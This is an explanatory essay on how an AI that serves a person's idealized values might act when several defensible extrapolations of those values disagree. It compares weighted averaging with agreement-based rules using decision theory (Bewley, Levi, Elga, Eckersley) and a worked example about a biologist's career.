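# Should an AI weight the possible idealizations of a person's values, or act only where they agree?

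## Why might a person have more than one set of idealized values?

An idealization, or extrapolation, of a person's values describes what she would want if her knowledge, reasoning or reflection improved in some specified way. Philosophers have used the idea since the nineteenth century to say what is good for someone whose present wishes rest on ignorance or confusion. In the 2000s, AI researchers took it up as a possible goal for AI systems, which would serve a person's idealized wishes. If several defensible ways of idealizing her values give different answers, the AI needs a rule for deciding how to act.

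*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author, traces the idea to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered identifying a man's future good with what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. John Rawls, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton later added conditions such as careful reflection and freedom from errors of reasoning. Many versions are based on what the improved person would advise the actual one to do, because the two can have different reasons to act. For example, someone who wants to see a film has reason to look up the session times, but a version of her who already knows everything does not.

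These philosophers wanted to define a person's good, and a definition has to give an acceptable answer in every case. An AI needs only a reasonably accurate method for finding out what a person values. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, an objection that defeats the definition may therefore be less serious for the method.

### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at, starts with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two closed boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but his helper knows the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him, and he would be disappointed and wish he had chosen box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even though he asked for box A.

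Extrapolating Fred here means imagining a Fred who differs from the real one only in his belief about which box holds the diamond, and asking what that Fred would choose. The step is so small that people take it without noticing and simply say that Fred wants box B. Knowing this doesn't settle how to help him. The helper could give him B, advise him to change his request, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him make the mistake so that he takes more care next time.

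Three notions from decision theory describe the case exactly. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose Fred has a credence of 0.7 that the diamond is in box A and 0.3 that it is in box B. A utility is a number that represents how strongly someone favours an outcome. Let the diamond have utility 100 for Fred and an empty box 0. Utilities have meaning only relative to each other. If a ruby has utility 50 for Fred, he is indifferent between getting the ruby for certain and having an even chance of the diamond, and doubling all three numbers would change none of his choices. An option's expected value is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence that the option will lead to that outcome. For box A that is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, and for box B it is 30, so Fred's request makes sense given his credences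 and utilities. His helper keeps Fred's utilities but uses a credence of 1 that the diamond is in box B, which gives an expected value of 0 for A and 100 for B.

Any sensible way of adding the missing fact gives this result, because the fact changes Fred's credences but not his utilities. People who propose extrapolation usually also want it to settle what a person should care about when her present concerns are confused or in conflict, and doing that changes her utilities.

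### Where the paths divide

Yudkowsky then asks Fred a harder question, which is what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. Fred is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, so to answer he would have to master whole disciplines and work through moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. He would need years of learning before he could write the program, and different versions of Fred, all starting from the same moment, would probably write different AIs. Some of his current wishes are already relevant, though. He would not want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system with paperclips, even if he may not know what a paperclip is.

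One reason is that people have conflicting wishes, which an extrapolation has to handle somehow. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred decides to kill Steve on the ground that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, and few readers will object. But the case is easy because Yudkowsky stipulates that Fred's wish to be a better man only grows stronger over the years. A surgeon who loves her work to excess and half wishes she loved it less is a harder case. Reflection might lead her to cut her hours, or to accept her ambition and drop the half-wish. Learning more about surgery, or about herself, need not favour either outcome. A designer who always lets wishes about wishes win has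 made that choice for her.

The order of a person's experiences may also affect their idealized values. Suppose a woman nurses her dying father for a year and then studies the economics of foreign aid. She may conclude that duties to those close to her are the centre of ethics, and treat the economics as advice on what to do with whatever is left over. Had she studied first, she might have seen that year of nursing as a permitted exception to a general duty to strangers. In both cases she knows the same facts and has had the same experiences, so requiring that an idealized person know everything relevant does not determine which view she would hold.

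A designer who wanted an AI to follow only the best way of reflecting would have trouble identifying it. In physics, one can judge a method of inquiry by whether its predictions come true. But if a person's values are hers to determine, there is no separate answer to check a method of moral reflection against, and somebody still has to decide how much a neat general principle should count against a stubborn intuition about a particular case. Yudkowsky would leave such questions to the people concerned, whose wishes would be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". That helps if a person has a settled view about how she should think, but many people have none or have several, and an AI that consults her extrapolated self must already have extrapolated her somehow. The extrapolated self's approval of the process that produced it doesn't settle much either, since converts generally approve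 of their conversion.

*Too many cooks* (Horne, 2022) gives an example of how much the idealized versions of one person can differ. Greenie wants health, close relationships and enriching experiences, and very much wants to protect the environment. One fully informed and coherent version of her becomes a marine biologist, another an investment banker in green technology, and a third, if nothing outside her own desires rules it out, an eco-terrorist. Each version starts from desires Greenie has now and trades some against others. Horne rejects giving priority to the version closest to the actual Greenie. Closeness could mean how many of her values are kept, how strong they are or how long she has held them, and several versions may tie. Besides, the reason for idealizing was that present desires are often mistaken. Horne concludes that the actual person is free to choose which ideal self to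 grant authority. An AI can use this answer only if she has chosen or if it can ask her.

Even a single fixed procedure for idealizing a person's values can give several answers, depending on when in her life it starts. The philosopher David Sobel raised this "too many voices" objection in 1994, and crazy88 and the co-author think it is as much a problem for an AI's method as for a philosopher's definition. A person's outlook changes over her life, so the improved versions of her at thirty and at sixty may give conflicting advice. Picking one date looks arbitrary, and combining the versions requires deciding how much weight each one's preferences get.

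### Rosati's doubts about the all-knowing advisor

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues against the ideal of a "birds-eye point of view", a standpoint that would encompass all the distinct outlooks a person would have in leading her different possible lives. If a self could reach this standpoint, she could compare those lives and report which was best, so the selves might disagree only because nobody has idealized them far enough. Norlin (1995) sets out Rosati's two objections in a review.

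A person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and an advisor who is a version of her that knows everything may care about other things. For example, if a blunt person hurts her friends by listing their faults, her advisor must feel for those friends to understand how it hurts them. If the blunt person has no such feeling, her advisor's wishes may not matter to her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself craves it.

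Rosati's other argument bears more directly on how many ideal selves a person has. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes as they were, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means cultivating certain sensibilities or suppressing them. To appreciate either life fully, one must already be a certain sort of person. An advisor able to appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that no constant character would remain to prefer either. If that is right, an AI looking for the one fully informed self will find several partial advisors, each able to appreciate only some lives.

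Norlin thinks the argument shows only that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to vexing problems, not that one is impossible. The criticism also applies only to accounts that require all the information there is, so an account that required only what the person herself is capable of knowing might escape it. But this reply does more to defend the theory than to show that a person has a single set of idealized values. Someone of limited capacity can take in only some of her possible lives, and which ones she takes in may affect what she ends up wanting.

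Reflection can also lead the versions of a person to agree. Yudkowsky imagines someone undecided between Detroit and Salt Lake City who, if she were a nicer person, would predictably move to Australia. Greenie's ideal selves may disagree about careers, but it is hard to believe that any of them wants the rivers poisoned. All these arguments rest on imagined people. They make it likely that some questions about what a person would want have several defensible answers, but we can learn little from them about how common such questions are in an actual life.

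### Admissible extrapolations and spread

Some descriptions of how a person might change plainly don't help us learn what she wants. Yudkowsky remarks that someone could use the word "extrapolation" for a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. Brainwashing also produces a person with new wishes. An extrapolation is admissible if it is a defensible reading of what the person would want. Deciding which extrapolations are admissible is hard in less silly cases, but whenever more than one is, the AI has to decide how to act.

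Spread is Yudkowsky's term for cases where an extrapolated wish becomes "unpredictable, intractable, or random". You might predictably want a banana tomorrow, predictably not want one, or predictably have a 30% chance of wanting one. The 30% may come from quantum chance, a fact the forecaster lacks, or a calculation too long to carry out. In the banana example, one way of looking ahead gives an uncertain result, while with the surgeon and Greenie, several ways of looking ahead may give firm but conflicting results. The term extends naturally to both kinds of case if spread is the extent to which a person's extrapolated wishes differ or are unpredictable, whether because the AI lacks a fact or because there is no fact to know.

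Yudkowsky distinguishes spread from muddle and distance. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if she got it but would complain indignantly if she did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the present person, and it ranges from wishes she would readily agree with to ones she would find incomprehensible. Distance can be great without any spread, because every version of a person might converge on something she cannot yet understand. Yudkowsky calls all these measures ad hoc and expected to replace them with something better.

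### Two ways to act on a divided answer

Under one proposal, the AI handles the disagreement much as Fred handled the boxes. It gives each admissible extrapolation a plausibility weight from 0 to 1, with the weights summing to 1, and picks the option with the highest weighted average value across the extrapolations. Under the rival proposal, the AI assigns no exact weights and acts only where all the admissible extrapolations agree. With only a 30% chance that the banana is wanted, a weighting AI would still buy it if the benefit of having it when wanted sufficiently outweighed the nuisance of having it when unwanted. An AI that requires agreement would not buy it unless even the version who does not want to eat it would like to have it in the house. Requiring agreement avoids the need to justify exact weights, but it may leave the AI with little to do, whereas weighting nearly always yields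 an answer.

Friends rarely face this choice. Yudkowsky thinks that a helpful human should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are unreliable at it and too inclined to meddle in each other's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should defer to him. A friend who follows this rule rarely reaches the questions on which the versions of Fred disagree. A friend who misjudges Fred has usually only given advice, which Fred can ignore.

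Extrapolating only a little from what a person asks for is less safe in a powerful AI. Yudkowsky imagines a genie that tries to explain to Fred why his wish is dangerous. Fred indignantly orders it to stop talking back, and the genie grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting it and shooting Fred. The more an agent can do, the worse it is to take a mistaken request literally, and the stronger the case for extrapolating further, to the point where a person's ideal selves differ.

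Yudkowsky suggests that uncertainty about what kind of person to become may affect hundreds or millions of other decisions. An AI that ran someone's finances, medical care and correspondence could resolve that uncertainty the same way every time, so one wrong weight would bias all those decisions in the same direction. A friend's occasional misjudgments would be smaller and would partly cancel out. Waiting for agreement has a similar problem, because one dissenting version of the person could block thousands of useful acts. In 2004, Yudkowsky advised leaving options open where spread is significant and waiting for people to decide, though he was writing about humankind as a whole. For one person, that works well as long as waiting does little harm. But Greenie grows older while the AI waits, and she loses the chance to enter some careers.

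## What does each rule tell the AI to do in the same case?

Ana is a biologist whose widowed father needs more help every year. Her AI can arrange her next ten years by applying for jobs, negotiating contracts and finding her a home. Suppose it has to decide without asking her anything more and has found three admissible extrapolations of her values. In extrapolations 1 and 2 she prizes research, and in extrapolation 3 she prizes care for family. If the AI does nothing, Ana stays in her present job. It could instead get her a flexible job near her family (option A), a research post near her family (B) or a research post at a much better laboratory abroad (C).

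| Option | Extrapolation 1 | Extrapolation 2 | Extrapolation 3 | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: flexible job near family | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| B: research post near family | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C: research abroad | 10 | 10 | -1 | -1 |

Doing nothing is the baseline, so a positive number means that the option is better than doing nothing according to that extrapolation. The table assumes that one unit of value means the same in every column. Adding up a row requires this assumption, though comparing numbers within a column doesn't. Changing the units in one column would alter some of the results below.

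Extrapolations 1 and 2 both rank C first, then B, then A. Extrapolation 3 ranks A first, B second, and C below doing nothing.

### Averaging with plausibility weights

Write vᵢ(x) for the value of option x on extrapolation i, and wᵢ for that extrapolation's plausibility weight. With n admissible extrapolations, the weighted value of x is

W(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x).

The AI chooses the available option with the highest W(x). The arithmetic is the same as for Fred's boxes, but the uncertainty is about which extrapolation to follow.

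Let p be the weight on extrapolation 3, and let extrapolations 1 and 2 have weights of (1 - p)/2 each. Option A then has a weighted value of 5(1 - p)/2 + 4(1 - p)/2 + 6p, which simplifies to 4.5 + 1.5p. The same steps give 5.5 - 0.5p for B and 10 - 11p for C. Doing nothing scores 0 whatever the weights.

As p rises, A's score rises slowly, B's falls slowly and C's falls fast. C and B have equal scores when 10 - 11p = 5.5 - 0.5p, which gives p = 3/7, or about 0.43. B and A have equal scores at p = 1/2. So the AI sends Ana abroad (C) if p is below 3/7, gets her the research post near home (B) if p is between 3/7 and 1/2, and gets her the flexible job (A) if p is above 1/2. With equal weights on all three extrapolations, p is 1/3 and the scores are 5 for A, 5.33 for B and 6.33 for C, so the AI sends Ana abroad.

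The weighted rule can choose a compromise over the option that the most plausible view ranks first. At p = 0.45, the two research extrapolations have a combined weight of 0.55 and both rank C first, yet the AI chooses B. Moving from B to C gains 4 units on extrapolation 1 and 5 on extrapolation 2 but loses 6 on extrapolation 3, and after weighting, the loss is slightly larger than the combined gains. The AI chooses B only in a narrow range of weights.

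How the AI divides weight between the two research extrapolations also affects the threshold between C and B. That threshold is p = 2/5 if all the weight not on extrapolation 3 goes to extrapolation 1, and 5/11 if it all goes to extrapolation 2. The threshold between B and A stays at 1/2, because B is better than A by exactly one unit on each research extrapolation and worse by one unit on extrapolation 3.

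Near a threshold, a small change in weight greatly changes Ana's life while barely changing the weighted value of the chosen option. At p = 0.42 the AI chooses C, with a weighted value of 5.38. At p = 0.44 it chooses B, with 5.28. The chosen option's value on extrapolation 3 rises from -1 to 5, and Ana spends the decade in a different country.

If C were the only alternative to doing nothing, an AI following the weighted rule would choose it for any p below 10/11. At p = 0.9, C still averages 0.1, so the AI would send Ana abroad despite giving 90% of the weight to a reading of her values on which going is a mistake. This happens because the mistake is small on that reading and the benefit is large on the other two. People who find this result reasonable will probably like the weighted rule, while those who find it reckless have a motive for requiring agreement.

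### Requiring agreement

Let b be the baseline. The strict agreement rule allows option x only if

vᵢ(x) > vᵢ(b) for every admissible extrapolation i.

A and B pass because all their scores are above 0. C fails on extrapolation 3. Weights and the sizes of gains and losses don't affect the result, so C would still fail if its scores were 1,000, 1,000 and -1. If no option passes, the AI does nothing.

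The permissive agreement rule allows option x unless there is an available option y for which

vᵢ(y) > vᵢ(x) for every admissible extrapolation i.

This rules out doing nothing, because A and B are both better on all three extrapolations. It allows A, which scores highest on extrapolation 3, and C, which scores highest on the other two. It also allows B, because A is better than B only on extrapolation 3 and C is better than B only on extrapolations 1 and 2.

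In Ana's case the permissive rule allows everything the strict rule does, and C as well, but in other cases it can forbid something the strict rule allows. Suppose the AI could also get her option D, the same flexible job as A at lower pay, with scores of 4, 3 and 5. The strict rule allows D because it beats the baseline on every extrapolation, but the permissive rule forbids it because A beats D on every extrapolation. The strict rule also permits the AI to leave the baseline without ever requiring it to, so an AI could follow the rule and do nothing even though every extrapolation ranks A and B above the baseline. A designer can rule out both D and inaction by having the AI act whenever some option passes the strict test, and choose only among options that also pass the permissive one. For Ana that leaves A and B. Whenever some option passes the strict test, at least one passes both, because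 any option that beats it on every extrapolation must also beat the baseline on every extrapolation.

Suppose a version of A adds one more free day a month, which matters only to extrapolation 3, so that it scores 5, 4 and 7. It ties with A on extrapolations 1 and 2, so the permissive rule as stated still allows plain A, though it is hard to see why an AI should ever choose that. We can fix this by counting y as better than x when y is at least as good on every extrapolation and better on at least one. The change makes no difference to the four options in the table.

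Neither agreement rule chooses between A and B. The AI's preferences between them are incomplete, meaning that it neither ranks one above the other nor treats them as equal. If A and B were equally good, any improvement to A would make it the better option. But if A scored half a unit more on every extrapolation, giving 5.5, 4.5 and 6.5, B would still be better on the first two and worse on the third. An AI that tossed a coin between them would be leaving a question of some importance to Ana to chance.

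### Why maximin is a different rule

Someone who wants a cautious AI might suggest maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst score is highest. In symbols, the AI maximizes minᵢ vᵢ(x). Under this rule, the AI would pick B for Ana, since B's worst score is 5, against 4 for A, 0 for doing nothing and -1 for C.

Maximin has no weights, but it differs from an agreement rule in two ways. It compares numbers from different columns, so it relies on the common scale, as the weighted rule does. It also ranks every pair of options, even when the extrapolations disagree. In this case it picks B, although Extrapolation 3 favours A.

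Maximin can even choose an option that scores below the baseline on one extrapolation. That cannot happen in Ana's table, where the baseline scores 0 on every extrapolation, so any option with a worst score above 0 beats it on all three. But if Ana already lived with her father, doing nothing might score 0, 0 and 4, and the only alternative 3, 3 and 2. Maximin would take the alternative, because its worst score is 2 and the worst score for doing nothing is 0. The strict rule would block it, because doing nothing scores higher on extrapolation 3.

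In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a more general version, in which a person judges each option by its lowest expected value over a set of probability distributions. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002) proposes a theory of choice for people who do not know the probabilities. Bewley distinguishes his theory from Gilboa and Schmeidler's because his does not require preferences to be complete.

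### Incomplete preferences as sets of utility functions

Economists arrived at the agreement rules by starting with a person who cannot rank every pair of options and asking how to describe her mathematically, rather than by starting with several sets of values and looking for what they had in common.

The standard theory comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern and concerns lotteries, which yield outcomes with known probabilities. They showed that if someone's preferences among lotteries satisfy certain axioms, a single utility function represents them all. One axiom, completeness, requires that for any two lotteries, she either prefers one or counts them as equally good. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) reports that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" whether treating this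 axiom as valid was appropriate.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory that drops completeness. He thought completeness was false as a description of people and hard to accept even as a standard for them. His theory still uses a single utility function. If a person prefers x to y, x gets the higher number, but x may also get the higher number when she has no preference between them. Ana's weighted value W is a function of this kind if every extrapolation has some weight. It ranks A above doing nothing, as all three extrapolations do, and it also ranks A against C, on which they disagree. In 1964 Aumann published a correction to one of his theorems, which was false as stated but true when a finite number of linear functions defines the preferences, as Ana's three extrapolations do.

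Representing incomplete preferences in both directions takes a set of functions. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the best-known result in 2004. Suppose a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy these conditions:

- Reflexivity: every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- Transitivity: if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, doesn't change how they rank. If B is better than doing nothing, an even chance of B or C is better than an even chance of nothing or C.
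- Continuity: roughly, a ranking that holds all the way up to a limit holds at the limit too.

Then there is a set U of utility functions such that

x is at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U,

where u(x) is the expected utility of lottery x. The list is that of von Neumann and Morgenstern, apart from completeness and some details of continuity. So an AI that ranks Ana's options only where her extrapolations agree can keep nearly all of standard expected utility theory.

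McCarthy and colleagues found that the theorem can fail when the space of lotteries has uncountably many dimensions. Preferences can then satisfy independence and a standard continuity condition even though no set of utility functions represents them. If the number of dimensions is countable, the two conditions guarantee that such a set exists. The lotteries over Ana's four outcomes form a three-dimensional space, so this exception does not affect her AI.

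A function in U may also tie two options, giving them the same number, even though the person strictly prefers one of them. In *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, Evren (2012) identifies which incomplete preferences allow a well-behaved set of functions that all respect her strict preferences as well. We can read "she prefers x to y" as "x is better by every function" only with such a set.

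Different sets of extrapolations can represent the same agreement ordering. If all three of Ana's extrapolations rank x at least as high as y, so does every weighted average of them, and adding those averages to the set would leave the ordering unchanged. The ordering is therefore the same whether the family extrapolation is the most likely reading of Ana or an unlikely one that barely counts as admissible.

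The choice of functions to put in the set matters far more. Suppose a designer included every utility function consistent with the comparisons Ana has already made. Aryal's *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (2025) shows that, with a finite number of alternatives, all those functions rank x at least as high as y only if she has already ranked them that way, directly or through a chain of other comparisons. An AI that required agreement would learn only what her comparisons already imply. To learn anything new from agreement, it would need a method of extrapolating her values that excludes some functions that fit everything she has said, and the designer would have to be able to defend those exclusions.

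### Choosing from an incomplete ranking

A theory of incomplete preferences describes how a person ranks her options but leaves open which one she should take. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has long argued for working with the "intersection" of several reasonable rankings, which keeps only the comparisons they share. In his 2016 lecture *Reason and Justice*, Sen distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which is not worse than any other. Ana has no optimal option and three maximal ones, A, B and C, so the permissive agreement rule tells her AI to pick one of those three. Sen rejects the idea that reasoning about a choice is unfinished until it finds the best option.

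Much of this work concerns societies. For instance, Miyagishima and Yoshida's *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (2026) combines Sen's approach with sets of utility functions for issues such as pandemic policy, where people disagree about how much inequality matters. The idea also applies to one person. *Unanimity of two selves in decision making* (2024) models a decision maker who ranks one act above another only if both an optimistic and a pessimistic assessment favour it.

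Peter Walley, a statistician, and Isaac Levi, a philosopher, proposed rules for choosing when probabilities are imprecise. Walley's is essentially the permissive rule with probability distributions in place of extrapolations. It rejects an option only if some alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Levi's is stricter, allowing an option only if it is best under at least one admissible way of evaluating all the options. Suppose Ana could also take option E, a post at a middling laboratory abroad with long visits home, which scores 7, 6 and 1. None of A, B and C beats E on all three extrapolations, so the permissive rule allows it. But a coin flip between B and C has expected values of 8, 7.5 and 2, which are higher than E's on every extrapolation. Levi's test therefore rejects E, because whatever the weights, at least one of B and C has a higher weighted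 average.

Whether B passes Levi's test depends on which evaluations count as admissible. If only the three extrapolations count, B fails because none of them ranks it first. If their weighted averages also count, B passes because it ranks first when p is between 3/7 and 1/2. Including the averages doesn't change the agreement ordering, as the last theory section showed in general, but here a designer who thinks the compromise is the obvious choice for Ana has a reason to include them.

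### Bewley's preference for the status quo

Unlike these rules, the strict rule gives doing nothing a special place. Its closest precursor is the theory that Bewley first circulated in 1986. The economist Frank Knight had distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Bewley makes the distinction precise by dropping completeness and giving the decision maker a set of probability distributions. She prefers one gamble to another if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that the decision maker stays with the status quo unless she prefers an alternative to it.

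In Bewley's model, people have definite tastes but indefinite beliefs. *Shape of Incomplete Preferences* distinguishes this from the case where beliefs are definite but utilities are not, which is closer to Ana's. Bewley's mathematics still applies if we treat which extrapolation is right as the unknown fact. If the set of distributions over extrapolations contains only one, preferences are complete and the AI follows the weighted rule. If the set is wide, an option will often beat the baseline under some distributions but not others. C has a positive average only when p is below 10/11, so inertia blocks C if any distribution in the set has p at or above 10/11, and allows it otherwise.

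Bewley wanted to explain why people who disagree about the chance of an event seldom bet on it, and why investors turn down ventures that they find hard to assess. In his theory, two people will bet on an event only if the lowest probability that one of them gives it is higher than the highest probability that the other gives it. The theory identifies the options that no alternative beats and that a person prefers to the status quo, which for Ana are A and B, but it does not predict which of them she will take.

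Bewley argues that inertia is consistent with rationality but not required by it, so someone who chose a plan that she could not rank against her present one would be equally rational. On his account, an AI that sent Ana abroad under the permissive rule would not be making a mistake in reasoning. A designer who prefers the strict rule needs another reason for it, such as the harm an AI can do when it acts on a contested reading of someone's life. She also needs to decide what counts as the status quo. Bewley usually means the plans a person already has, and Ana's plans may differ from what would happen if her AI did nothing.

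### Two kinds of uncertain objective

Eckersley (2019) describes both approaches in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. He argues that an AI making high-stakes decisions should not have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes with certainty. It could instead use a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked, or a probability distribution over complete orders, so that it might be 70% sure that one outcome is better than another.

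His argument starts from population ethics, where philosophers have proved that several attractive principles cannot all hold. The proofs he uses involve a series of outcomes. One principle implies that the second outcome is better than the first, another implies that the third is better than the second, and so on, until a final principle implies that the first is better than the last. No complete ranking can contain such a cycle. His theorems depend only on the cycle, so they apply equally to a single person with conflicting convictions.

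Suppose that Ana, as she is now, has three firm convictions. She thinks research abroad (C) is better than the post near home (B) because the laboratory is much better. She thinks the post near home is better than the flexible job (A) because it is at least research. And she thinks the flexible job is better than going abroad because nobody should leave an ailing father for a career. So she ranks C above B, B above A, and A above C.

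Eckersley first asks how many of these three comparisons a partial order must leave open. It must leave at least two. If the AI left only A and C unranked, it would still rank C above B and B above A, so by transitivity it would have to rank C above A. Ana's extrapolations disagree about all three pairs, so her agreement ordering leaves all of them open.

With probabilities, the AI can reduce the chance of violating each conviction only so far. Eckersley proves that in a cycle of n + 1 steps, at least one conviction has a probability of 1/(n + 1) or more of being wrong. Any complete ranking without ties must break the cycle somewhere, so the probabilities of the possible breaks add up to at least 1. Since there are n + 1 places for a break, these probabilities can't all be below 1/(n + 1). For Ana's three convictions, the largest probability is at least 1/3. To get it down to 1/3, the AI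 would need three rankings, each with a probability of 1/3 and each violating a different conviction. But Ana's two research extrapolations violate only the conviction that A is better than C, and her family extrapolation violates the other two. The largest of the three probabilities is therefore p or 1 - p, whichever is greater, and it is never below 1/2.

These results set the minimum uncertainty a consistent AI must have. They do not help it decide which of Ana's convictions to doubt, and Eckersley accepts that acting on an uncertain objective is a further problem. For unranked options, he lists doing nothing, asking for human supervision, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better option, treating the options as equally good, and doing research to break the tie, but he finds none of these ideal. He also thinks AI systems trained on human comparisons wrongly treat people who decline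 to answer as ignorant or nearly indifferent, when they may be torn between aims that do not trade off against each other.

Probabilities allow more definite rules. One of his suggestions is that the AI take the action most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the next highest by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. At p = 0.45, C has a 0.55 chance of being Ana's best option, A has a 0.45 chance, and B has none because no extrapolation puts it first. With a required margin of 0.05 the AI would send her abroad, and with a margin of 0.2 it would ask. The weighted rule instead picks B at the same p. A rule based on the chance of being best needs no common scale, but it ignores how much Ana stands to gain or lose, so it never picks B, the compromise.

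Eckersley hopes that uncertainty will also make AI systems safer. He conjectures that a powerful agent with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower others unless they threaten a wide range of those objectives, since an agent unsure of what is right has more reason to tolerate other people's choices. The weighted rule is a problem for this conjecture because it averages the uncertain objectives into one complete ranking. With p fixed at 0.45, Ana's AI makes the same choices as an AI that is certain A is worth 5.175, B 5.275 and C 5.05. It will behave differently from a confident AI only if it expects to learn more and change its weights. Under the strict agreement rule, uncertainty affects what the AI does even if it never learns anything, because the AI will not take an action that even one extrapolation ranks no higher than the baseline.

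## Does rationality require the AI to use precise weights?

Ana's AI can follow the weighted rule only if it has a number for p. Several arguments in decision theory are meant to show that a rational agent must have numbers of this kind, because without them it will knowingly pass up a sure gain or trade its way into a loss. If one of these arguments succeeds against the agreement rules, a designer would need a very good reason to use those rules. But most of the arguments are about belief, and applying them to values gives different results.

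### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues against the view that thin evidence can justify an imprecise credence. In his example, a stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. The question is how confident you should be that more toothpaste comes next. You have no statistics about such bags, and nothing favours 54% over 18%. Many philosophers conclude that even someone with unlimited computing power should have only a range of probabilities, say from 10% to 80%.

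Suppose an agent has that range for some claim H, and a bookmaker offers her two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A: she loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

She knows from the start that both offers are coming, learns nothing about H in between, cares only about money, and values every dollar equally. If she takes both bets, she gains $5 whether or not H is true. She doesn't have to take both, since someone nearly certain of H would do better with bet B alone. But if she refuses both, she gives up a certain $5. Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both.

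An agent with a precise credence x in H never refuses both bets. Bet A has an expected value of 15(1 - x) - 10x, or 15 - 25x, which is positive when x is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of 25x - 10, which is positive when x is above 0.4. Every x is below 0.6 or above 0.4, so at least one bet always has a positive expected value. If her credence is instead a range from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet has a positive expected value for some numbers in the range and a negative one for others. Each bet then seems optional for her, which would allow her to refuse both.

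Elga considers every way he can think of for such an agent to choose, and rejects them all. Levi's and Walley's rules let her refuse both bets. Levi had noticed this and accepted it, because he thought she had no duty to use the same probabilities for both choices. Elga finds that implausible but admits he has no further argument against it.

A stricter rule would have her bet as if her credence were the midpoint of her range, 45%. She would then take both bets. But she would also value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. If the evidence about the stranger's bag is too thin to justify a credence of exactly 45%, it also seems too thin to justify that exact price.

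The remaining rules link one choice to the next. Under one, her credences narrow when she acts, so refusing bet A leaves her with a range from 60% to 80%, and she then takes bet B. Elga replies that, by the same reasoning, putting on a rain poncho would make someone more confident of rain without learning anything about the weather. Under another, she forms a plan to take bet B when she refuses bet A, and keeps to it. Under the last, each refusal is reasonable on its own, but refusing both bets in sequence is not.

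Elga argues against the last two proposals with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. On one day she is offered bet B after refusing bet A, and on another she is offered only bet B. Her beliefs and what she stands to win or lose are the same on both days, so Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to take bet B on the first day but leave it optional on the second. He thinks a rule against breaking plans, with no further justification, is as arbitrary as a rule against breaking mirrors.

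If he is right, a rational agent has some precise credence, so Ana's AI needs a value for p. But he leaves open whether the evidence always permits only one such credence, so his argument wouldn't show which value to use.

### Two offers for Ana

Elga does not apply his bets to values, but we can adapt them. Suppose for now that only two extrapolations of Ana's values are admissible, number 1 (research) and number 3 (family). Her AI can sign her up for a long field season and, soon afterwards, arrange a long unpaid leave for her to look after her father. The score for taking both offers is the sum of their separate scores.

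| What the AI arranges | Extrapolation 1 | Extrapolation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Field season only | 15 | -10 |
| Care leave only | -10 | 15 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

An AI that applies the strict agreement rule to each offer separately refuses the field season because of extrapolation 3 and the leave because of extrapolation 1. Ana ends up with neither, although the package scores 5 under both extrapolations. Elga's agent was at least allowed to take one of the bets, but the strict rule forbids both offers. The result is also bad by the AI's own standard, because the AI is supposed to act where the extrapolations agree, and here it ignores their agreement because the benefits come in two parts.

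An AI following the permissive rule may take or leave each offer, so it might also refuse both. An AI following the weighted rule never refuses both. With weight p on extrapolation 3, the field season is worth 15 - 25p and the leave 25p - 10, the same formulas as for the bets, so at least one has a positive value. The AI doesn't need to know that a second offer is coming or remember the first. This is probably the most useful consequence of the two bets for a designer, because an AI that runs someone's affairs for ten years will not have a list of future offers.

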